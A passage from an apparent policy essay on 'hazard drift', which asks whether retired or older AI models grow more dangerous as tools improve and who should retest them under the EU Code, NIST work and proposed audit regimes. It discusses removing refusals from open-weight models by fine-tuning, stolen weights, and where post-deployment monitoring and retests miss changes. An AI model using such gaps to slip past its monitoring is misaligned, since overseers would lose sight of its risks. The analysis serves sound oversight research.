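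The October reports announce the removal from ChatGPT but don't confirm that it happened on the scheduled day. OpenAI's next announcement suggests that it did. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026), the company said in November that GPT-5.6 would leave ChatGPT on 23 December, and that it would "generally continue to retire models that are two generations back". For the API, TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), which uses prices from 1 December, lists GPT-5.5 among the models with no shutdown date. If OpenAI gives its usual six months' notice, GPT-5.5 will stay on sale there until at least June 2027.

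GPT-4o, an earlier model, followed the same pattern. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with no changes to the API at that time. According to TecAdmin's calendar, the last GPT-4o text models are due to be removed from the API eleven months later, on 14 January 2027.

When OpenAI removes a model from ChatGPT, casual users lose access to it, but programmers, who are most able to give it new tools, can still use it. OpenAI will therefore have fewer conversations to learn from, though any increase in the model's danger would probably appear first in those that remain.

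OpenAI has signed the Code, and GPT-5.5 came out after the rules took effect. If the model counts as one with systemic risk, its removal from ChatGPT doesn't end OpenAI's duty to monitor it, because it remains on the market through the API. The six-monthly update requirement has probably lapsed, since OpenAI now sells several newer models that it presents as more capable.

Retiring a model does not show that anyone has reassessed its danger. OpenAI explained that retiring old models frees computing power for newer ones. That commercial reason would apply equally to a harmless model and to one that had become dangerous.

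Another company sometimes still sells a model after its developer has retired it. Amazon and Google sell access to Anthropic's Claude models through their cloud services and set their own retirement schedules, so a Claude model could remain available there after Anthropic had withdrawn it from its own service. Anthropic would still have a developer's duties under the Code, but it might see less of how people used the model.

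### When only the weights are left

When OpenAI shuts a model down, developers can no longer use it through the standard API, but the company may still have the weights. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. The Code doesn't specify whether such a model is still on the market, but it probably is, because a customer is still paying to use it.

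The Code requires post-market monitoring only from a model's release until its retirement from the market. The duty to update the Model Report has no stated end, but a developer that no longer collects information about a model is unlikely to find reason to update its report.

Security duties last longer, because Commitment 6 of the Code requires a signatory to protect a model's weights until it publishes them or securely deletes them. The signatory must keep a register of every device and location that holds a copy, encrypt stored copies, and check at least every six months who has access. The protection must work against at least an outside group of roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Countries are still trying to compile a similar inventory for poliovirus. The register is much easier to make while the staff who stored the copies still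 work at the company.

Under the Code's broad exemption, a signatory does not have to give a model this protection if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one open-weight model, because nobody gains much by stealing something worse than what they can download. But the Code refers to "capabilities" in general, so it is unclear whether the exemption would apply if the open-weight model were better at most tasks but worse at biology, which might be the reason the older model needed protection.

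Better tools could also make stolen weights more dangerous. Anthropic once narrowed its security standard, partly because it thought theft contributed little to the risk of amateurs making weapons. Greenblatt disagreed in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, arguing that thieves might take a model for other reasons, such as its commercial value, and that the weights could then spread widely and become a greater risk as people found better ways to draw out the model's abilities. By then, the developer would be unable to restrict them.

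Preserving a retired model's weights makes it possible to retest the model later, but doesn't ensure that anyone will. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included some users' attachment to particular models, the value of old models for research, and the possibility that models have interests. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it expressed. These commitments don't include retesting retired models for dangerous abilities, although Anthropic would be able to do so.

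The Code requires signatories to keep a detailed description of their tests and results for at least ten years after a model's release. That would give a future tester something to compare new results with. But signatories can delete the weights and don't have to keep the old test software working.

A retest would matter most if a retired model came back. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then soon restored it after some paying customers said they needed more time to switch. If a model returned after two years, much better tools would be available, and its last tests might date from its first release. The Code requires a full assessment before a developer places a model on the market, but in EU law "placing on the market" means making a product available for the first time. A returning model might therefore not need a new assessment unless the developer already had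 grounds to update its report.

### Open-weight models

Researchers who test an open-weight model can use fine-tuning to remove its tendency to refuse, but nobody can withdraw the copies that people already have. TecAdmin recommends open models to readers who are tired of rewriting their software, because an open model "never gets retired". That helps honest users, but it also means the developer cannot end the risk later.

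Open release also undermines a common test in which a developer asks a skilled team, before release, to get the most dangerous behaviour it can out of a model. If the team is at least as good as any likely attacker, its best result is an upper limit on what attackers could achieve. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that this limit fails if scaffolding or training methods improve radically, because no team can stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community".

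Redwood Research proposes that developers both forecast and monitor such improvements. For monitoring, a developer would set up a fixed version of the model that errs on the side of overstating what users can currently do with it, and would rerun its evaluations as methods advance. If the results were worrying for a hosted model, the developer could restrict access. For an open-weight model, it could only warn people, help defenders prepare and think harder about its next release, but these are still good reasons to run the evaluations.

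The Code's definition of monitoring fits these models poorly. A signatory that took down its download page and stopped offering an open-weight model would probably no longer have to monitor it. Other sites could still host copies, so the number of users might not fall.

### Do stronger open models make old ones harmless?

There is a good argument against rechecking most old models for new dangers. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If the lag had been the same for GPT-5, then for the last 9 to 12 of the 16 months it was on sale, attackers could have downloaded an open model at least as good at hacking. A new tool that improved GPT-5 would usually have improved the open model too. Developers might better spend their time checking new models, which can do things that no open model can.

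Old models often have weaker safeguards than new models from the same company, and OpenAI says that models it labels "legacy" no longer receive updates. But an attacker can remove an open model's safeguards completely. Weak safeguards on an old hosted model therefore matter mainly in the months before an open model matches its capabilities, or in fields where no open model has done so.

The results on cost are mixed too. TecAdmin lists OpenAI's prices per million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The table shows what a job with a billion input tokens and 100 million output tokens, sent in short prompts, would cost at these prices.

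| Old model | Cost of the job | OpenAI's recommended replacement | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $2,250 | GPT-6.2 Sol | $3,000 |
| GPT-5 mini | $450 | GPT-6.1 Terra | $1,500 |
| GPT-5 nano | $90 | GPT-6 Luna | $150 |
| o3 | $2,800 | GPT-6.2 Sol | $3,000 |

The old model is cheaper in every row, and GPT-5 mini costs less than a third as much as its replacement, which might matter to an attacker who needs millions of attempts. But GPT-6 Luna is cheaper than GPT-5 mini, so the advantage disappears if Luna can do the same job. These prices are all for hosted models. Running a large open model takes expensive hardware, owned or rented, so a poorly funded attacker may still find a cheap old hosted model attractive for a while.

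When someone runs an open model on their own computer, the developer has no record of what they do. This gives careful criminals another reason to choose an open model. As misuse moves to where nobody can see it, the early signs of hazard drift become harder to collect.

The argument also relies on a lag measured only for cyber tasks, and the lag in biology could be longer or shorter. A tool may also help some models more than others. The adapter that raised GPT-6 Astra's puzzle scores relied on OpenAI's own features, and a similar improvement could make an old closed model more capable than an open one that had overtaken it.

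Users don't always find a newer model a full substitute for the old one. One of the people TechRadar quoted complained that GPT-5.6 Sol was "the only model usable for cybersecurity research". A single online comment is weak evidence, and the user didn't explain whether the old model was more skilled or just refused less often, which a tester would want to know.

When a stronger open model is available, an old closed model adds little danger, but the overall danger may still be high. If new tools make the old model able to help with a serious attack, they have probably done the same for the open model, which nobody can recall. The open model's availability is therefore a fair reason to skip testing the old one only if somebody has recently tested the open model with current tools.

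### What a retest would have to measure

Let S(m, h) be the score that model m gets on a dangerous-capability test with harness h. The hazard drift caused by better software is

D = S(old model, new harness) − S(old model, old harness)

Most published comparisons report a new model's score minus an old model's. Suppose an old model scored 10% with old software, a new model scores 50% with new software, and the old model would score 35% with the new software. The 40-point gap looks like progress between models, but anyone who still has the old model can gain 25 of those points by running it with the new software.

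The best-known recent tests don't provide D for a dangerous ability. The ARC-AGI-3 scores come from puzzle games. In their tests of GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek's R1, AISI and CAISI compared models with one another rather than with the same models' earlier results. Developers may have run proper retests and kept the results private.

After Google starts redirecting requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a researcher who repeats an old test under that name will get a newer model's score and could mistake the difference for hazard drift. Anyone running a retest also has to decide which tools to include. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* gives the example of a coding assistant trained in January that has no information about software libraries released in March. With a search tool, the assistant can look them up even though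 its weights haven't changed, and a retest without search would miss this ability.

Shared standards would help, but in a report for NIST on monitoring AI systems after deployment, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as still at an early stage.

### When retesting could stop

A duty to retest every model forever would soon become unmanageable. OpenAI scheduled eleven models or versions for shutdown on 23 October 2026 alone, not counting fine-tuned ones. Retesting those eleven every three months would mean 44 rounds of testing a year for products that no longer earn money.

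Only secure deletion of every copy clearly ends the need to keep checking whether a model has become more dangerous. Deletion also ends research on the model and makes old results impossible to check, which is a loss for safety too. For a retired model in secure storage, a developer could reasonably stop checking once an open-weight model had outperformed it in each dangerous field, with both models using current tools. A higher general ranking would not be enough, for the same reason that the Code's security exemption is uncertain.

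A developer that decides to stop monitoring a model would need to set conditions for reopening that decision. Theft of the weights and a plan to bring the model back into service are the clearest. A new tool that works unusually well with that family of models would be another, but the developer may not hear about it after monitoring stops.

People can keep using an open-weight model after its developer closes, so retesting it has no natural end point. Retesting a model becomes less useful when a stronger open model replaces it in practice. Testing of the strongest open model in each dangerous field should therefore continue after testing of weaker ones has stopped.

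## Ways of dividing the duty

Professionals who monitor AI systems have not agreed on who should be responsible for it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) lists "Who is responsible for monitoring?" among the field's open questions. A participant at one of the workshops behind the report also asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

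CAISI, part of NIST, held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One was for federal officials, one for invited outside experts and the largest for members of a NIST consortium. The report credits about 200 experts from outside government. Its attendance figures for the three workshops add up to 216, although an appendix gives the total as more than 250. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from the organisers' notes. Two reviewers sorted the statements by theme and did the same with excerpts from 87 papers. That collection grew from a handful of papers chosen by CAISI's experts.

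A collection like this can show that informed people consider a question unsettled, and it can describe obstacles they have met. It cannot show how common a view is, because the participants were not a random sample and one person can supply several quotations, or which answer works, because nobody tested any. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, claims no more than that, describing the main contribution as documenting challenges and reporting experts' views.

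CAISI closed its literature search in June 2025, a month too early to include the EU's published Code of Practice, the most detailed attempt so far to assign the duty. Participants mostly used "drift" to mean that systems perform worse as conditions change, whereas hazard drift usually involves a model from which people can get more capability.

More research may not settle who should monitor. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems on which scientists disagree from those where everyone agrees on what to do but organisations fail to do it. The choice of who should monitor depends partly on facts, such as who has the records, but somebody with authority still has to assign the job.

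### Five tests for a duty-holder

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, advises an organisation to take on a task if it has enough information and capability to act usefully, or substantially more than others involved. The opportunity to develop that capability also counts, which is valuable because a developer could otherwise avoid the duty to retest by never building the tests. The guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses developers of the most advanced models.

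The rule can point to more than one organisation. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) discusses public comments sent to the agency, which is part of the US Commerce Department. Some commenters favoured making developers accountable because they know most about how a model works. Others favoured deployers, the companies that put a model to use, because much of the risk depends on where and how people use it. NTIA concluded that both should be accountable. It wanted developers to tell deployers about intended uses, and deployers to report back on their changes to the model and its actual effects. Those reports could reveal hazard drift early, but if two companies share a duty to notice it, each may assume that the other is looking.

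The choice of duty-holder should therefore depend not only on who has the information and can act on it, but also on who benefits from silence, who pays, and who will still be there if the company or laboratory closes.

| Candidate | What it sees | What it can do | Gains from silence? | Who pays | Still there after a closure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Use of its hosted models, and any retest it runs | Restrict or withdraw hosted models | Yes, a higher rating can cost sales | Its customers and investors | No |
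| Government institute | Models it tests | Publish and warn | Little, unless its government is protecting an industry | Taxpayers | Yes |
| Outside researchers | New tools and open-weight models | Publish and warn | Little, unless a developer pays them | Funders or developers | Yes, while funding lasts |
| Cloud host | Computing use, and sometimes the model | Cut off a customer | Yes, it earns money from use | Its customers | Usually |
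| User | Their own results | Report, or stop using the model | Often, since they may lose a useful tool | The user, in time | Yes |
| Laboratory | Its own cultures, staff and accidents | Tighten its precautions at once | Yes, stricter precautions cost money | Its funders | No, but its stocks may survive |
| Surveillance agency | Cases and circulating strains | Warn | Little | Taxpayers | Yes |
| List-keeper | Mostly what others send it | Change the official rating | Little, though a revision takes work | Taxpayers | Yes |

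No candidate passes every test. The developer is best placed to see a change in a hosted model and act on it, but it also has the most to lose from a higher rating and may not outlast the model. Public bodies have nearly the opposite strengths. This is a good reason to split the work, so that the developer has to look for changes and report them, and somebody with less money at stake judges the result.

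People tend to overlook the last test. Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of retired models holds only while the company exists. If a developer went bankrupt, a buyer might acquire its weights without the staff who understood how the models had been tested. Laboratories have already had this problem. In Bethesda, smallpox vials were left behind in rooms that one agency took over from another.

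### How long a rating stays wrong

Choosing who reviews a rating does not settle how often they should do it. Suppose a list-keeper reviews a rating every T months and then needs d months to put a change into effect. If the hazard crosses a threshold at a random moment between two reviews, the wait for the next review is anywhere from zero to T months and averages half of T. The mean delay before the new rating applies is

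T/2 + d

The law requires a review of the US select agent list every 24 months, and the latest changes took about 11.5 months to go from proposed rule to effect. If a pathogen is equally likely to become more dangerous at any time between reviews, the mean delay before the list reflects the change would be about 23.5 months, with a range from 11.5 to 35.5. Reviewing the list every six months would reduce the mean to about 14.5 months if rulemaking took the same time.

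The formula assumes that every review takes place on time and finds the change, but the last select agent review alone took almost five years. Reviewers can also miss things. If each review has a probability p of finding the change, independently of earlier reviews, it takes 1/p reviews on average to find it. The first comes after T/2 months on average and each further one adds T, so the mean delay becomes

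T × (1/p − 1/2) + d

| Months between reviews (T) | Chance that a review finds the change (p) | Months to act (d) | Mean delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 100% | 11.5 | 23.5 |
| 6 | 100% | 11.5 | 14.5 |
| 6 | 100% | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 40% | 11.5 | 23.5 |
| 6 | 20% | 11.5 | 38.5 |

The detection chances below 100% are invented. The 1.2 months is roughly how long a developer acting promptly would need under the EU Code to run an evaluation and send in an update. A check every six months that finds the change 40% of the time does no better than a perfect check every two years, and one that finds it less often does worse. Even this comparison overstates the value of frequent light tests, because it treats the reviews as independent. Reviews that use the same old harness will probably all miss the same change.

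The assumption that danger increases at a random moment between reviews is doubtful for AI. Developers assess a model just before release, and programmers start building tools for it straight away. If most of the added danger appears in the first weeks, the wait for the next scheduled review will be closer to the full interval T than to T/2.

An event trigger can shorten the wait because a report can prompt a review before the next scheduled one. Suppose half of all cases produce a report one month after the hazard rises, and the other half wait for a review held every two years. The average wait falls from 12 months to about 6.5. But a trigger works only if the change produces an event that someone notices. Immunity to H2N2 influenza faded without any such event, so reviewers still need fixed dates as a backstop.

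Neither kind of review shortens d. With a d of 11.5 months, the old rating stays in place for almost a year even if the alarm is instant. Giving the list-keeper interim powers, such as those CDC used for the SARS hybrids in 2021, may shorten the delay more than having it meet more often.

### Developers retest and outsiders audit

Several US laws and bills would leave the main duty with developers and have outsiders check their work. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) compare them in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. In Illinois, the auditors who check developers each year must be financially independent of them. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require assessments every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department. A California law passed in September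 lets organisations apply for official status as verifiers but doesn't require developers to use one.

Under the federal bill, the average wait for a review could be three months if the assessors retest older models with current tools. If they assess only new models and current safeguards, old ratings would not change. Kalkar and colleagues note that evaluation methods can become invalid even when the system has not changed, and they call for research on how often to update those methods. They also want verification to continue after release, using incidents and experience from real use.

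Under this arrangement, an auditor needs fewer people to check that a retest took place than it would need to run one. But whoever chooses the auditor can choose a lenient one. Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that failed to get the top rating for its securities from one agency could try another, so agencies had a reason to please the banks. An AI developer could similarly prefer an auditor who never asks about old models. Requiring auditors to be financially independent helps, but they would still want the same clients to return the next year.

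### A public body that retests

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), an early paper on this question, looked at how other industries divide the work. It ranked nine audit regimes, mainly in the United States, by how critical the audits were and how much public bodies took part. An audit counted as more critical if the risks were uncertain or could harm outsiders, if the information was sensitive, or if a company's claims were expensive to verify. Public bodies were heavily involved in aviation safety and nuclear cybersecurity. Private auditors did most of the work on radio devices and company accounts, where there was far more to check and less at stake for public safety.

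The researchers derived a three-step procedure from these cases. A government first asks whether the audit is critical enough to need an independent auditor. It then considers who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could acquire them efficiently, and finally matches the audit to a suitable body. For AI, the researchers recommended that public bodies take part directly in the most sensitive model tests, including those that involve examining a model's internal workings or using extensive tools to draw out dangerous abilities. Private auditors under public oversight could examine a company's governance and security, and run simpler tests that need only the model's inputs and outputs.

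By this reasoning, retesting an old model with new tools is work for a public body, because it is expensive, hard to standardise and likely to produce information that attackers could use. But Stein and colleagues also found that public bodies struggle when there is a lot to audit. Old models accumulate. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's releases at about two months. If each model stayed on sale for 16 months, as GPT-5 was due to, one developer would have about eight on the market at once. Testing each twice a year would take 16 rounds a year for that developer alone.

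Stein and colleagues estimated that a public body in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees for audits. They called their estimates rough and said they hadn't measured whether any of the nine regimes worked well. Some of their measures were also crude, such as the number of Google News results as a proxy for public concern. The study therefore gives reasons for public testing but doesn't prove that it would catch more.

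Kalkar and colleagues disagree about the public body's role. They want one body to decide who qualifies as a verifier and check the quality of their work, but not to run evaluations itself, because it would then be supervising its own work. They don't think it has to be part of government, and suggest it might be wise to protect it from political shifts and public-sector salary caps. The disputes over British access to new American models in 2026 support their worry about politics. But a private verifier needs someone to commission the test, and an old dangerous model may have no paying customer left. A public institute could keep a small team for such models and leave routine retests to others.

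### A shared fund for retesting

Money is a practical obstacle under any of these arrangements. Participants in the NIST workshops said that companies may avoid monitoring because of its cost, and that either the methods must become cheaper or companies must spend more. One-off evaluations are easier to fund than monitoring with no obvious end.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund that companies must pay into, with fees that reflect how much work their systems require. A separate administrator would choose the evaluators and pay them for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever the result. A company could object to an evaluator who had a conflict of interest or lacked qualifications, but it couldn't pick its own.

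The part most relevant to hazard drift is a protected reserve for repeat tests and incident response. The administrator would release this money when documented risks or new evidence justified it, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto the work. The money would be available before anyone knew which model it would be needed for. Kalkar and colleagues also want companies to pay in advance and the law to specify what happens if one becomes insolvent. A retest could then go ahead even after a developer had closed, if somebody still had the weights.

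Companies already help fund outside oversight in other fields. US public companies pay compulsory fees to support the board that oversees their auditors, and drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992. Meta funded its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on its platforms, through a trust that began with $130 million for six years. The trust separates the board from Meta's daily business, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. This reliance is a reason to make the fee for old models compulsory, since a company's interest in a product fades once the product stops earning money.

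The proposal's four authors all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and their field would gain work from a compulsory fund. This conflict of interest doesn't make their argument wrong, but legislators should get an independent estimate of the cost before they set the fee.

**Secrecy.** Developers worry that outsiders will leak trade secrets or instructions for misuse. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators work in controlled environments with limits on copying, and have an arbitrator make binding decisions in disputes over access. If a company still withheld something important, the evaluators could report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. The company and the oversight body would see the full findings, while the public would learn the result, its limits and exactly what the evaluators had tested.

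This protects secrets reasonably well but passes warnings on slowly. If an evaluator found that a free tool made one company's old model dangerous, other developers might learn of it only through anonymous summaries of many evaluations. An urgent notice that named the tool but omitted the first company's confidential details would be more useful to them.

**False alarms.** A retest can also raise a rating that should have stayed the same. Rao and colleagues cite work by CAISI which found that an AI agent may produce different results when given the same task twice. Suppose a developer runs 44 rounds of testing a year, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. It should expect about two false alarms a year, each of which could lead it to restrict a harmless product. If a second, independent test with the same false-alarm rate had to confirm each alarm, the expected number would fall to about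 one every nine years.

If each test independently detects a real danger 80% of the time, requiring a second test to confirm the first lowers the detection rate to 64% and adds to d. A sensible compromise is to restrict the riskiest uses after the first alarm and change the rating only after the second. The protected reserve could pay for the second test, so the developer would have no financial reason to refuse it.

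### A standing register of models

An evaluator with money and access also needs to know which models exist and when someone last tested them. A standing register could list every version, where it is still sold, who holds the weights, which tools the last testers used, when the next review is due and who is responsible for it. If a company closed or changed hands, the entry would remain, and a regulator could see that no one was responsible for the next review.

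GPEI's public table of poliovirus facilities does something similar for laboratories. AI companies already hold much of the equivalent information, since signatories of the EU Code have to track copies of their weights and document their tests. California is planning a register of AI auditors, which will help developers find someone to do a test but won't show which models are overdue for one.

Publishing the whole register would be unwise, because a list of storage sites would help thieves and a list of models that nobody had retested would help attackers choose one. The public version could show that a model exists and who is responsible for it, while the regulator kept the rest. A register costs little compared with the tests it records. Its main danger is that a recent date may reassure readers even if the test used obsolete tools.

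### Where the pathogen comparison breaks down

Governments pay for disease surveillance because a wild virus has no owner who could be charged for the work or who could withdraw the virus if surveillance found a problem. The developer of a hosted AI model earns money from it and can restrict it within hours. Copying disease surveillance too closely would therefore make taxpayers pay for monitoring that the developer could reasonably fund.

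Infections also leave evidence that a model's hidden abilities do not. People and animals fall ill whether or not anyone expected them to, and a doctor or veterinarian may then send a sample for analysis. If a model gains a dangerous ability that nobody uses, there are no cases to count, so testing has to supply much of the evidence that case reports provide for disease. A tester can run the same model thousands of times under different conditions, which no one could ethically do with a virus and human volunteers.

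Changes in an AI model's surroundings are often easier to date than mutations in a virus. Viruses mutate unobserved, and scientists may work out when a mutation occurred only months later, as they did with H5N1 in cattle. Programmers usually announce useful tools and release them on a known date. A monitor who follows these releases can start retesting the model before any harm occurs, although criminals will keep some tools to themselves.

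Open-weight models fit neither side of the comparison. Nobody can recall them, just as nobody can recall a wild virus, but they produce no patients whose illness would reveal a new danger. However, a public institute can test the exact weights that an attacker has.

Cloud hosts might see some of what customers do with open models on rented computers. But they might have to look at private work to do so, and participants in the NIST workshops were still asking how to review system logs without invading privacy. These checks would also miss people who run models on their own hardware.

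The duty to keep testing open models therefore suits a public institute better than the models' developers, who cannot see or stop most of the use. The developers could still help pay for the testing. Charging them a fee at release would raise the money while they could still choose whether to publish the weights.
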